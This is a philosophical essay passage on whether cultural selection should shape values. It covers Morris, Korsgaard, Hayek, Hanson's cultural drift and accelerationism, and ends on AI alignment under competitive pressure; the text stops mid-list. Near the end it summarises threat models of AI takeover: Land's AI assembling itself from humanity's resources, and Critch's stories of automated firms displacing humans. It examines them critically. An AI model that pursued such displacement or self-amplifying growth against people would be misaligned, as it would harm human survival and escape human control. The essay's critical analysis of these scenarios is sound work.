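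Morris concedes the old man may have been joking, but thinks the answer came from one value system and the students' surprise from another. Foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, mostly value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Morris argues that how a society gets its energy determines how it can organise itself, and that each kind of organisation rewards different values.

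*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli 2016) sets out how selection is supposed to favour different values in different economies. Foragers move about and own little, and anyone who is bullied can leave and camp elsewhere, so hierarchy is hard to maintain. Farmers have to stay near their fields, and their societies do best, economically and in war, if many people accept orders and divide up the work. Fossil fuels then made economies change so fast that societies gained an advantage by letting people use their own initiative. Societies with unsuitable values lost wars, fell behind or copied their neighbours.

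Morris's evidence about hierarchy comes largely from what people told visitors. When someone asked a man of the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, why they had no chiefs, he answered that they were all headmen, each over himself. Twentieth-century anthropologists found that peasants in many countries thought that knowing one's place was part of being a good person. Peasants who rebelled usually accused a particular king of breaking his side of the bargain rather than objecting to having kings. By contrast, in an international survey that Morris cites, 81 per cent of people said that equality between men and women was important, although in India only 60 per cent did.

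The figures for violence are more striking and less certain. Morris estimates that about one forager in ten died by violence, compared with perhaps one in 20 people in farming societies and fewer than one in 100 today. In the lecture *Each Age Gets the Bloodshed it Needs*, Morris (2016) put the decline at 90 per cent over 20,000 years. Anthropologists were slow to notice how violent foragers were because the groups are so small. A band of 12 people who live for 30 years on average has about four deaths in a decade. If one death in ten is a killing, the band has one killing every 25 years, and few anthropologists stay with a band for even two years.

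However, rates of violence do not reliably show what people think of violence, since a strong police force can reduce killing among people who still think revenge is honourable. The evidence about farmers has a similar weakness, because most of them could not write, and a peasant who tells a stranger that lords deserve respect may just be careful. Ranalli adds that many farming societies had a ruling class of warriors, often descended from herders, who were much keener on hierarchy and war than the people who worked the fields. He also thinks social organisation explains values better than energy does. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice had some fairly modern values long before anyone burned much coal, perhaps because trade rewards initiative and needs reliable laws.

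Whichever cause is more important, Morris's account has the same gap as the example of the berries, between what people valued and what selection favoured. If he is right, hierarchy spread because societies that accepted it produced more food and larger armies. But a peasant who bowed to his lord valued deference, and may have believed that God had put the lord there. He was not thinking about how much energy his society captured.

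### Does a value survive its explanation?

In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply published in Morris's book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) objected that values can have the effects Morris attributes to them only because people believe they are true. A peasant who thought deference was merely a good way to fill granaries would have no reason to defer when the granary was full or nobody was looking. Morris's explanation therefore depends on people's beliefs about what is right, and those beliefs are about lords and God, not energy.

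Korsgaard distinguished the values a society holds from the values it ought to hold. She suggested that farming let some people amass power and property, and that they and their supporters developed ideologies that distorted morality. On her view, farming did not create a new set of correct values, and people are only now beginning to correct the distortion, with the help of science and widespread literacy.

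Korsgaard had raised the problem of explanation and belief much earlier, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). In the eighteenth century, Bernard Mandeville claimed, at least ironically, that politicians had invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard allowed that this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose. But explaining why people follow a rule doesn't show that they ought to follow it. People who believed Mandeville's explanation would stop being committed to those practices, since nobody would give up their heart's desire because a politician wanted to keep them in line.

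Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, makes a related complaint that biologists who look for the beginnings of morality in the kindness of apes neglect the ability to do something because one thinks one ought to. The same action can come from different motives. In the 1992 lectures, she imagines a philosophy student whose department requires a course in logic. The student might take it because she sees that logic is useful, because she fears losing her degree, or simply because it is required. A peasant might similarly bow because he thinks that order keeps the peace, because he fears a beating, or because he thinks a lord is owed a bow. He values deference itself only in the last case, but a historian who knows only that he bowed can't tell which case it was.

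Morris answered that elites could not have fooled farmers for ten thousand years. He wrote that the farmers he has met are shrewd and that their ancestors would have seen through such a trick. In his view, those ancestors accepted hierarchy because it was common sense in a farming society. He also rejected Korsgaard's distinction between the values people hold and the values they ought to hold. He thinks evolution has given humans some general concerns, such as fairness, and that each society interprets them in the way that works for it. He found it odd to ask what people would value if they did not have to get energy from somewhere.

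Morris is right not to assume that peasants were fools. But a practice can last for thousands of years without anyone being fooled if those who refuse to follow it are beaten, as Boyd and Richerson's work on punishment implies. Morris also leaves Korsgaard's main objection unanswered, because shrewd peasants who thought hierarchy was right still believed something about what lords deserve. If they only thought it prudent to obey, then hierarchy was not one of their values, and Morris's theory would explain only their behaviour.

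Morris argues that people who did not know what position they would occupy would choose hierarchy for a farming society. Ranalli also objects that this confuses the society that is likely to outcompete others with the society one would want to live in. Rome lasted for centuries, but that did not make life better for its slaves. Someone who had to live in the ancient world might well have preferred to live among the Essenes, a small and fairly egalitarian Jewish sect.

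Another of Morris's critics, the classicist Richard Seaford, objected to his idea of success. According to Pitetti's review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2017), Seaford thought Morris had treated competition and efficiency, which modern capitalism prizes, as the forces behind all cultural change. Morris dismissed the charge. Seaford's objection does not refute Morris's history, since armies competed long before capitalism, but it is a fair warning against assuming that societies wanted whatever values helped them win.

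### Turning an outcome into a value

An outcome that selection favours can nevertheless become a held value. It does so if people meet three conditions:

1. They represent the outcome, though not necessarily in a scientist's terms.
2. They act on it when circumstances change. If their usual practice no longer produces the outcome, they look for another way to get it.
3. They still endorse it once they learn why they have it.

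The first condition excludes the plover, which probably has no thought of deceiving anyone. The second shows which of several linked outcomes people care about. Sex and reproduction used to go together, but contraception showed that many people would choose sex without reproduction. The second condition also excludes things that people say they value but do nothing about.

The third condition comes from the tradition that Korsgaard calls reflective endorsement, in which she includes David Hume and John Stuart Mill. Philosophers in this tradition first explain why human nature makes us feel bound by morality, then ask whether, all things considered, we have reason to accept its claims. Learning the origin of a value need not weaken it. A mother who learns that parental love evolved because it helped genes spread does not usually love her daughter any less, since genes were never her reason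 for loving her. Mandeville's story is more damaging because it implies that people's reasons for being virtuous were false.

The third condition should concern what people would endorse if they learned where their values came from, because few people know this and young children plainly care about things. Someone who meets only the first two conditions still has a goal, like a smoker who crosses town for cigarettes but wishes he didn't want them. The third condition is hard to test, because what people say about a value may depend on who explains its origin and how.

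The philosopher John McDowell gives a reason for including reflection anyway. According to Macdonald's *The Two Natures*, McDowell holds that a creature that can't examine what it takes to be a reason is only being caused to act. Macdonald thinks this draws too sharp a line between reasoning and the rest of nature. Biology already has standards, since a heart can fail to do what it is for, and selection can work through learning within a single life as well as through inheritance. Macdonald may be right that selection produced our ability to reason, but the third condition requires only that people have that ability and use it.

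### Does humanity value economic growth?

Selection may well have favoured economic growth. Countries that grew richer could pay for larger armies and attracted imitators, so the institutions that produce growth spread. It is less clear that humanity values growth.

Some governments clearly value economic growth. Economists began to measure national income in the modern way in the 1930s, and in 1961 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set a target of increasing their combined output by 50 per cent in a decade, or about 4.1 per cent a year. China's government announces a growth target in most years. When the financial crisis of 2008 reduced its exports, it announced four trillion yuan of extra spending to keep the economy growing. It had growth in mind, and it changed its methods when the old ones failed. If its leaders learned that states adopted such targets partly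 because growing states had beaten the others, they would probably keep theirs, since growth also pays for things they want.

Most people want things like better pay, a secure job or a house, and don't set targets for economic growth. One person can get a pay rise at another's expense even if the economy isn't growing. Acting on these wants often increases output, much as acting on a desire for sex often increases the population. We can test whether people want growth itself by looking at cases where it conflicts with other things they want. The average German worker now works over a third fewer hours a year than in 1950. Germans have taken part of the gains from better machines as free time instead of producing still more. In 2020, governments around the world closed businesses to slow a pandemic, knowing that output would fall. This shows that growth was not their overriding aim, though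 they may still have valued it, since people often give up one thing they value for another.

Governments and many economists value growth, and a great many people value its benefits. Others reject growth as a goal when they think about it, for example because of its effect on the climate. Wide support for growth or its benefits does not make growth a value of humanity as a whole.

### When followers discover what a norm is for

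The conditions give a different result for manioc. Villagers might soak the roots for three days because their parents did, without knowing that the third day prevents konzo, a disease that cripples the legs. In that case, preventing konzo is at most the function of the third day. Once a nurse explains this, the villagers can soak the roots with that outcome in mind, and hardly anyone would reject the outcome on learning where the custom came from.

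We can observe whether people act on a value when circumstances change. In the Democratic Republic of Congo (formerly Zaire), health workers taught women in villages with konzo to wet their manioc flour and spread it out for a few hours so that the cyanide escapes as gas. Many women adopted the method, and the health workers reported no new cases while the programme lasted. If the women had cared only about keeping the custom, they would have had no reason to add a new step.

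Learning why a norm has lasted can also destroy it. Suppose a congregation forbids its members to question the priest, and they believe the rule protects them from error. They then learn that it has lasted because it kept a long line of priests in their jobs. They can now see how to protect those jobs more effectively, but they have no wish to do so.

A third possibility is that people endorse the outcome but lose the means of achieving it. David Sloan Wilson and others think that belief in a watchful god spread because it made people keep their promises. Believers who became convinced of this might agree that keeping promises is valuable. But a belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is true, so they could not go on believing in the god for that reason. Those who had no other reason to believe would need another way to keep one another honest, perhaps contracts and courts. This illustrates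 Korsgaard's objection to Morris, since the belief made people keep their promises only while they held it for other reasons.

### If treating a group as an agent works

Some philosophers would call all this unnecessarily strict. Interpretivists hold that wanting something just is behaving in a way that others can reliably predict by assuming that one wants it. This is Dennett's intentional stance, applied here to groups, and the American philosopher Deborah Tollefsen defends a view of this kind in *Groups as Agents* (2015). Interpretivists do not think we must look inside a group for a mind, just as we do not look inside a friend's brain before concluding that he wants a drink. If we can reliably predict what a company will do by assuming that it wants a larger market share, then on this view it does want one, and no further fact is needed.

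The view is strongest for organised groups, because their decisions can differ from those of their members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown this with examples like this one. Three trustees of a charity are considering a new clinic, and each thinks it should open only if it is needed and the charity can afford it.

| | Is it needed? | Can we afford it? | Should we open it? |
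|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the charity's rules require the trustees to vote on the first two questions and act on the result, the charity will open the clinic, even though two of the three trustees think it should not. An observer could predict this by treating the charity as an agent that opens clinics when they are needed and affordable, and that judges this one to be both, but not by asking each trustee about the clinic and counting the answers. The charity also keeps minutes, gives reasons and can reconsider, so an organised group like this can meet all three stricter conditions too.

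Interpretivism can also reveal wants that an organisation has never announced. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. In 1958, after a vaccine had brought the disease under control, it turned to birth defects instead of closing. This would have surprised someone who assumed that it wanted only to defeat polio, but not someone who assumed that it also wanted to survive. In this case, its leaders did want to keep it going and discussed what it should do next. But charities that happen to find a new cause will outlast those that don't, so a researcher who looks only at old charities could find an apparent wish to survive even if none of them ever had one.

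For loose groups, interpretivism is more demanding than it first appears, because assuming that a group wants something has to predict the group's behaviour well. If humanity wanted economic growth, we would expect it to remove the largest obstacles to growth. In 2011 the economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates that letting people move freely between countries might raise world output by 50 to 150 per cent, because the same worker usually produces far more in a rich country than in a poor one. Other economists think these figures are too high, but even a tenth of the gain would be enormous. Rich countries nevertheless restrict immigration, because many of their citizens want them to. We could have predicted this from what voters and governments wanted, but not from the assumption that humanity wanted growth.

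An interpretivist can fairly answer that people are inconsistent too, and that we still say a man wants to lose weight even if he sometimes eats cake. But the man has one body and one memory, and his wish to lose weight explains things that his other wishes don't, such as why he joined a gym. "Humanity wants growth" would have to explain something that the wants of people, companies and governments don't. Bennett's rule for attributing beliefs and wants sets the same standard.

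An interpretivist might attribute wants to some loose groups. A crowd leaving a burning theatre is easy to predict if we say that it wants to get out, though only because each person in it does. Where the members do not share the want, an interpretivist may still attribute it to the group, but only in a thin sense. Dennett was willing to attribute simple beliefs and desires even to a thermostat, which does not consider whether the room ought to be warm. A collective could have wants of that sort even if every member, on reflection, rejected what it wanted.

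## Should people side with what cultural selection favours?

People may have a reason to go along with cultural selection even when it pushes their society towards an outcome that they would not choose on reflection. Customs that have survived may contain useful knowledge that nobody can state, and people who trust their own judgement instead may do worse. This argument treats selection as evidence of what works. Some writers make the bolder claim that people should help the process for its own sake, whatever happens to them. A person can accept either argument and reject the other.

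### Hayek on inherited rules

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) started from prices. In a 1945 essay, he imagined a source of tin disappearing, or somebody finding a new use for the metal. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin, although hardly any of them know what has happened. He thought no planning office could collect all the information behind such a price.

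He later made a similar argument about morals in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that rules about property, contracts and honesty spread because the groups that followed them grew and prospered, even though few of their members understood why the rules helped. He thought people still resent these rules because human instincts evolved in small bands, and that socialism appeals to those instincts and leads people to overestimate how much they can plan. Scholars dispute how much of the book its editor, the philosopher William Bartley, wrote.

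Bitter manioc, with its two unexplained days of waiting, is the kind of case that supports Hayek's argument. But the argument's strength depends on how many real tests a rule has passed. Suppose that half of all new rules help the groups that adopt them and half harm them, and that in each crisis a group with a helpful rule is twice as likely to survive as a group with a harmful one. The odds that a surviving rule is helpful are then two to one after one crisis and 32 to one after five. If a rule has lasted only because an empire enforced it everywhere, groups with the rule never competed against groups without it, so its age is no evidence that it helps.

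Hayek did not think that survival makes a rule good. He remarked in the same book that cockroaches have also survived for a long time, and that this gives them no moral value. *More Fatal Conceits*, by the American economist Robin Hanson, quotes passages in which Hayek accepts that people may use reason to examine and reject traditional principles, if they proceed cautiously and a piece at a time. Hayek thought new factual knowledge had already removed some of the basis for traditional sexual morality, and he expected it to change substantially.

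Hanson finds a gap in Hayek's argument. Cultural evolution led many simple societies to prevent capitalism and many later governments to restrict it, and it seems to have produced socialism too, so anyone who trusts inherited culture should ask whether these restrictions are also adaptive. Hanson thinks Hayek really relied on economic theory, and on the correlation between capitalism and wealth, to decide which products of cultural evolution to trust.

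Hanson trusts reason less than Hayek did. He thinks the kinds of analysis people have used over the last few centuries were not good enough to change morals while keeping them adaptive. His main evidence is the fall in birth rates, so he disagrees with Hayek most sharply about sex and the family, where Hayek was most willing to see tradition change.

### Cultural drift

Hanson calls the problem cultural drift. He compares it to driving, in which a car stays on the road only if the bends are gentle enough for its speed and the driver can see and react in time. He described the mechanism in *Our Big Oops* (2025) and restated it in October 2026 in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*. It runs roughly as follows:

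1. Selection improves a culture only if there are enough variants, enough pressure on them, and enough stability for the better ones to win before conditions change.
2. Some features, such as the way a firm manages its staff, can vary between small groups. Basic values can vary only between large groups, because people punish neighbours who deviate from them.
3. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Nations absorbed them, and the elites of those nations then came to share most of their values.
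4. War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures that went wrong. Rich, healthy and peaceful cultures hardly ever die.
5. The world economy once took about a thousand years to double and now takes about twenty, so conditions change some fifty times faster.
6. Peasants resisted new values, whereas modern societies give their highest honours to activists who change them.
7. Shared values therefore wander at random, or slip back towards those of foragers, with more leisure and less religion.

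These changes make one another worse. Suppose that a norm's best setting moves by one unit each generation, and that selection removes a fifth of the gap between the norm and that setting. The gap settles at five units, where selection removes one unit per generation. If the best setting then starts moving by five units a generation and selection removes only a fiftieth of the gap, the gap grows to about 50 units after ten generations and eventually settles at 250.

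However, Hanson has to assume that competition between whole cultures was once the main form of cultural selection. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, which summarises one of his talks, starts with the premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Many biologists would reject the first part, because they explain adaptations such as eyes and wings by selection among members of the same species. Hanson has a better case with norms, since one family cannot adopt a new marriage system by itself. But people can sometimes change these norms together. Chinese reformers helped to end foot-binding by forming associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom collapsed in a few decades without any culture dying out.

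In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues almost the opposite, that modern competition selects too hard. It rewards whoever does best on a measurable proxy for what people want, which removes the variety that long-term adaptation needs. For instance, a film studio that judges scripts only by past ticket sales will make many similar films. Hanson and Tan could both be right, because a studio can face strong selection pressure while its society's values face very little. But if Tan is right, extending markets to more of life, which Hanson favours, could reduce variety further.

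### The Amish in three hundred years

Hanson considers falling fertility the clearest sign of drift. He writes that the number of babies born each year peaked in 2016, that world population will begin to fall in about thirty years, and that innovation will then slow to a stop. In 2024, the United Nations projected a later population peak, in the 2080s.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, double in number about every twenty years. Hanson suggests that such groups could replace the present world culture, as Christians took over the Roman Empire after growing at a similar rate for three centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish, and fifteen doublings in 300 years would bring their number to 13 billion.

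But the result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the Amish took forty years to double, there would be only about 72 million after three centuries. The Roman comparison is also loose, because Christianity gained many of its followers by converting adults, while the Amish make few converts and grow by having large families whose children mostly stay. They also rely on the surrounding society for hospitals, markets and defence, which they would have to provide for themselves if they replaced it. Hanson calls his forecast a straightforward projection of current trends, and it deserves only as much confidence as such a projection.

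### Adaptive for whom?

A trait is always adaptive for something, and Hanson usually means for a person's lineage. He anticipates readers who don't mind being maladaptive as long as they achieve their other goals. He replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. This is correct, but it gives no reason to be adaptive to people without that wish, such as someone who wants to cure a disease and doesn't care whether she has great-grandchildren. People can also influence the distant future without descendants. Kant had no children, but his ideas have lasted for more than two centuries.

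If the beneficiary of cultural selection is a set of ideas, falling fertility may not be drift. Ideas about education, careers and small families have spread across most of the world within a few generations, which looks like strong selection that doesn't favour having children.

Hanson's concern about a single world culture suggests a good answer. A practice that leaves its followers with too few children can spread only while there are outsiders to convert. Once everyone follows it, the population shrinks with each generation. The Amish and the Haredim matter to Hanson because they are outsiders who are unusually good at resisting conversion.

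A culture can clearly win without being better. A reader of *Hanson-Caplan*, a 2026 conversation between Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan, noticed that the two men use different standards. Caplan assumed that modern Western culture is winning because it is better, while Hanson expects insular religious groups to beat it in the Darwinian sense.

Past selection favoured slavery and conquest in many places. Slave plantations enriched the states that ran them, and conquerors spread their languages, laws and religions. This success doesn't show that the practices were right. If it did, abolitionists would have been wrong until they won. Hanson doesn't claim otherwise. He lists democracy, pacifism, gender equality, open intellectual inquiry and the refusal to beat children as features of today's culture that were rare in earlier ones and may disappear. He advises people who value them to mix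 them into adaptive cultures, because "only adaptive cultures last". He therefore assumes that a value can be worth preserving even if selection now disfavours it.

He takes no pleasure in his diagnosis. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he says that his culture's songs and stories bring tears to his eyes, but that he can no longer stay loyal to its norms.

Old rules may also fail in new conditions. Hanson's advice is to "change hows, not whys", which means experimenting freely with methods but being conservative about basic goals. *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (Hanson 2026) gives the reason in its title. But goals can go out of date too. Where half of all children died, a couple who aimed to have four could expect to raise two. If nearly all children survive, the same goal doubles the population every generation, so having fewer children was at first a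 sensible change. Lower child mortality does not explain why birth rates in many countries have since fallen well below two children per woman. Hanson could fairly answer that nobody can tell in advance which goals will suit new conditions, so many different groups should try different ones.

### Betting on survival

Hanson would rather find a substitute for the old kind of selection than bring it back. In *Our Big Oops*, he considered splitting the world into many insular groups, or reviving poverty, war and disease, and acknowledged that the drawbacks would be severe. By October 2026 he had three other proposals. Societies could let capitalism run nearly every area of life. Small groups could follow speculative markets in which traders bet on the group's future adaptive success. Large groups could use similar markets to pursue an ambitious goal that a collapse of civilization would prevent.

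For example, a town might let people trade an asset that pays out according to how many residents and descendants the town has in a hundred years. If the price fell when the council announced a policy, the council would drop the policy. Traders who judged badly would lose money and influence, so the town could learn from their failed bets without having to fail itself.

Such a market can at best predict which policies will lead to a goal, and people still have to choose the goal. A council that cared only about the market price might ban contraception or make it hard to leave the group. Hanson's plan would also require many people to start caring about how well their group survives. If he persuaded them, they would come to value what selection favours, but he would have to do so by appealing to things they already care about.

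In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, also from October 2026, Hanson compares his ideas with those of four earlier writers who wanted societies to direct their own evolution. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner warned in 1971 that a culture that puts freedom or dignity above its own survival may lose out to one that does not. C. S. Lewis had objected that man's power to remake himself means the power of some men to remake others. Skinner thought this was inevitable and concluded that societies must find ways to control the controllers. Hanson complains that none of the four explains how to stop leaders from pretending to manage culture well while serving themselves and their allies. He hopes markets can prevent this.

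In *Cultural Scope* (November 2026), he makes a more modest proposal and suggests letting shared culture determine fewer things. If medicine, law and universities relied less on prestige, more of their practices could vary from place to place, and drift in the shared culture would do less damage. He admits that nobody understands well what determines how much of life a culture controls. This is the easiest of his proposals to accept, because people can favour local experiments without caring about the long-term success of their lineage.

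### Capital that builds itself

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, another of Hanson's four writers, saw evolution as more than a guide. In 1987 he called it "the prime process visible in the universe, to which we have to conform". He proposed a religion called Beyondism, which included eugenics, to bring human desires into line with what evolution requires.

The British philosopher Nick Land gives capital a similar role. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that "must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources", the enemy being humanity. Land later became a leading writer of the anti-democratic movement known as neoreaction.

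The science fiction rests on a claim about feedback. Firms spend their profits on better machines, which bring in more profit, which pays for still better machines. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) contrasts this loop, which amplifies change, with a thermostat, which cancels any departure from a fixed temperature. Land thinks capital is nothing more than this runaway process. In an earlier essay he called it "teleoplexy", meaning roughly that the process takes over purposes people already had. People trade to get what they want, and the growth of trade then becomes an end that everything else serves.

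A process can reinforce itself without having a purpose. A forest fire dries out the trees ahead of it and so spreads faster, but it has no goal. Under Nagel's test, a goal-directed system corrects for disturbances, as Land's thermostat does and a runaway process does not. The owners' desire for money is enough to explain why a company moves abroad to avoid a tax, though Land could cite the move as an example of capital getting around an obstacle.

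Land's best argument is based on competition. His blog post *Against Orthogonality* (2013) attacks the thesis that nearly any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. He claims that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will out-compete one with any other goal, and asks, "Do you really want to fight this?"

Fodor's frog example shows what is wrong with the claim. An intelligence that wants only to make paperclips also has a reason to improve itself, since a more intelligent one can make more paperclips. While self-improvement is useful, it behaves just like an intelligence that values self-improvement for its own sake, so competition cannot favour one over the other. In the same way, competition could not favour a frog that snaps at flies over one that snaps at black dots if all the black dots around them are flies. If self-improvement stops being useful, the paperclip maker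 has the advantage, because it has a reason to stop improving itself.

Land concedes that people won't benefit. He wrote in *Meltdown* (1994) that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." In another essay he compared human brains to medieval villages, as cramped places where thinking had to begin but doesn't have to stay.

### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a more cheerful movement. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible, many of whose members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that "Beff Jezos", one of the founders, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He and another founder, "Bayeslord", set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They propose to follow the "will of the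 universe", on the following grounds:

1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and gives off more heat. The American physicist Jeremy England has proposed that this helps explain how life began.
2. Futures in which matter does this are exponentially more likely than others.
3. Intelligent civilizations capture energy especially well, and capitalism helps them do it.
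4. People should therefore speed up the growth of technology and markets.

The word "exponentially" refers to work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In simplified form, Crooks showed that if a process raises total entropy by Δ*S*, then

P(process) / P(exact reversal) = *e*^(Δ*S*/*k*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A process that raises entropy by 10*k* is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process running backwards. This is why a broken cup never reassembles itself.

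However, the equation compares a process with its own reversal. It does not show that, of two possible futures, the one that gives off more heat is more likely. A can of petrol would release a lot of heat if it burned, but it can sit in a garage for years. England's equations also depend on how easily matter can get from one state to another, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a civilization.

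Giving off heat is also a poor measure of life or intelligence. The lifeless Moon absorbs nearly nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches it and turns almost all of that into heat, while the Earth absorbs about seven-tenths.

The founders of e/acc care more about the survival of consciousness than of humanity. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and expect consciousness to move into machines so that it can spread to the stars. They also say we need not worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would out-compete them. They give no good evidence for this, and even if they are right, it would not reassure a parent who wants her children to live.

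The American investor Marc Andreessen made a more popular case in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and named both Land and Beff Jezos among the movement's patron saints. But he insisted that the machine works for people, and so disagreed sharply with Land about the fate of human beings.

### From "tends to" to "should"

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that anyone should help. In *Knowing Thyself*, Cosmides and Tooby (2004) grant David Hume's point that nobody can derive "ought" from "is", but add that anyone who wants a more just society needs facts about human nature to know what will work. Hayek and Hanson can accept this, because they mostly tell people how to get things they already want. Jezos and Bayeslord need another premise, perhaps that whatever the universe makes likely is good. That premise would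 also make it good that bodies decay and stars burn out, since the same laws of physics make both likely.

They could instead say that intelligence and consciousness are good and that faster growth will produce more of both. This position is more reasonable, but it no longer relies on the universe's tendencies for its justification. People would have to weigh more intelligence against other things they care about, including their own survival.

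The claim that nobody can stop the process isn't a reason to support it either. If the claim is true, the process will continue without supporters. If supporters do make a difference, people have a choice and need a reason to choose acceleration. Land's question about whether anyone wants to fight has the same weakness, since doctors fight ageing and death even though they always lose in the end.

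The English biologist T. H. Huxley argued in 1893 that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it. This goes too far, because selection also helped to produce parental love, and nobody should oppose it for that reason. The fact that selection favours an outcome is not in itself a reason to promote or resist it.

Verdon also argues, more practically, that societies that embrace growth will outlast those that fear it. Like Hanson's similar argument about lineages, this applies only to people who want their society to last. They would also need evidence that growing as fast as possible is a good way to make it last, since a society that grows recklessly may destroy itself.

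### Red flags and speed limits

Critics in late 2026 were answering a case for acceleration that had little to do with thermodynamics. In November, *The red flag (not that one)* (John Q, 2026) criticised Andreessen, a Meta board member, for claiming that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen had also compared resistance to AI with the nineteenth-century British laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of motor vehicles. He was appealing to human welfare and historical experience, which people can check and which are better grounds than the will of the universe.

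The history does not support him very well. John Q explains that Britain introduced the red flag for steam-driven traction engines, which might scare horses, and dropped it in 1878, before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. Speed limits followed, but drivers largely ignored them, and the government abolished them in 1931. In 1934, when barely a tenth of households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them walking or cycling.

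In 1935 the British government introduced a speed limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and had the police enforce it. Road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year. Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by around 99 per cent. Safer cars, better roads and better medicine explain much of the long decline. But the British slowed their cars, kept the benefits of driving and saved lives, so slowing a technology does not always cost lives. Whether slowing AI would cost lives depends on what AI would do in the meantime, which we can't learn from the history of cars.

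## Should AI alignment resist selection pressures, and can it?

Britain's speed limits applied to every driver, so nobody fell behind by obeying them. An AI company that slows down on its own may lose customers, investors and staff to companies that don't. This is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want or what is good. Engineers could learn to build such systems and still see worse ones spread because they earn more money or win more battles.

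Selection can favour good outcomes as well as bad ones, so anyone who argues for resisting it has to show that competition between AI systems, or between the people who use them, would lead to something people would reject on reflection.

### Where the worry comes from

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. These minds might save effort by handing one mental task after another to specialised programs, until the economy was still busy but nobody in it was conscious. In a second scenario, the minds stay conscious, but those that spend time on music, jokes or friendship lose out to those that only work. Bostrom thought that humans might have evolved such pleasures partly to show off their health and intelligence, whereas a digital mind could prove its abilities more easily by taking a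 test. He concluded that people could control their long-run evolution only through a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave the worry its popular name in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the demon Moloch stands for much that is cruel in modern civilization. In *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts, he explains that nobody literally blames a demon, but that describing a system as if it were an agent makes clear how little it resembles one. Dennett made a similar disclaimer about Mother Nature, and readers can easily overlook either one.

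One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so all of them earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. He gains $299 by switching it off whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way, they all earn nothing again.

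*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and suggests assuming 95 per cent instead. That small amount of altruism would not be enough by itself in the lake example. Switching off a filter costs the other farmers a total of $999, so a farmer who counted a stranger's dollar as five cents would weigh about $50 of harm against his gain of $299. He would have to count it as 30 cents to keep his filter on. But a few farmers who care a little might be willing to report or shun the cheats, which would change the incentives for everyone else.

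The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more general version of the problem in March 2021. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine causes it. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes his definition of RAAPs as processes that are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process". He thought wars and economies were fairly obvious examples.

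In one of the stories, companies hand their management to AI systems and begin trading mainly with other automated companies. Together these companies are self-sufficient, and they use up resources that people need to live. A manager who objects changes little, because her board replaces her or her company loses business to a competitor.

Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, asked where in this story the owners lose out. He argued that a firm whose AI systems serve its shareholders can automate and trade as fast as any other, and the shareholders can spend the profits as they like. Critch answered that firms that aim only to acquire more tend to beat those with other aims, such as helping people have good relationships with their children. How much this matters depends on how large the advantage is and how long it lasts.

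### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that 1 per cent of a population holds values that make it grow 1 per cent faster in each period than everyone else. The ratio of fast growers to the rest starts at 1 to 99, and has to reach 99 to 1 before the fast growers make up 99 per cent. That takes *n* periods, where

1.01ⁿ = 99 × 99 = 9,801, so *n* = ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924.

If a period is a human generation of 25 years, this takes about 23,000 years. If it is a week, as it might be for software that copies itself, it takes about 18 years. Starting from one in a million instead of one in a hundred only doubles the time, so it is only slightly reassuring that hardly anybody holds such values now.

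The result depends on several assumptions, and each of them could fail:

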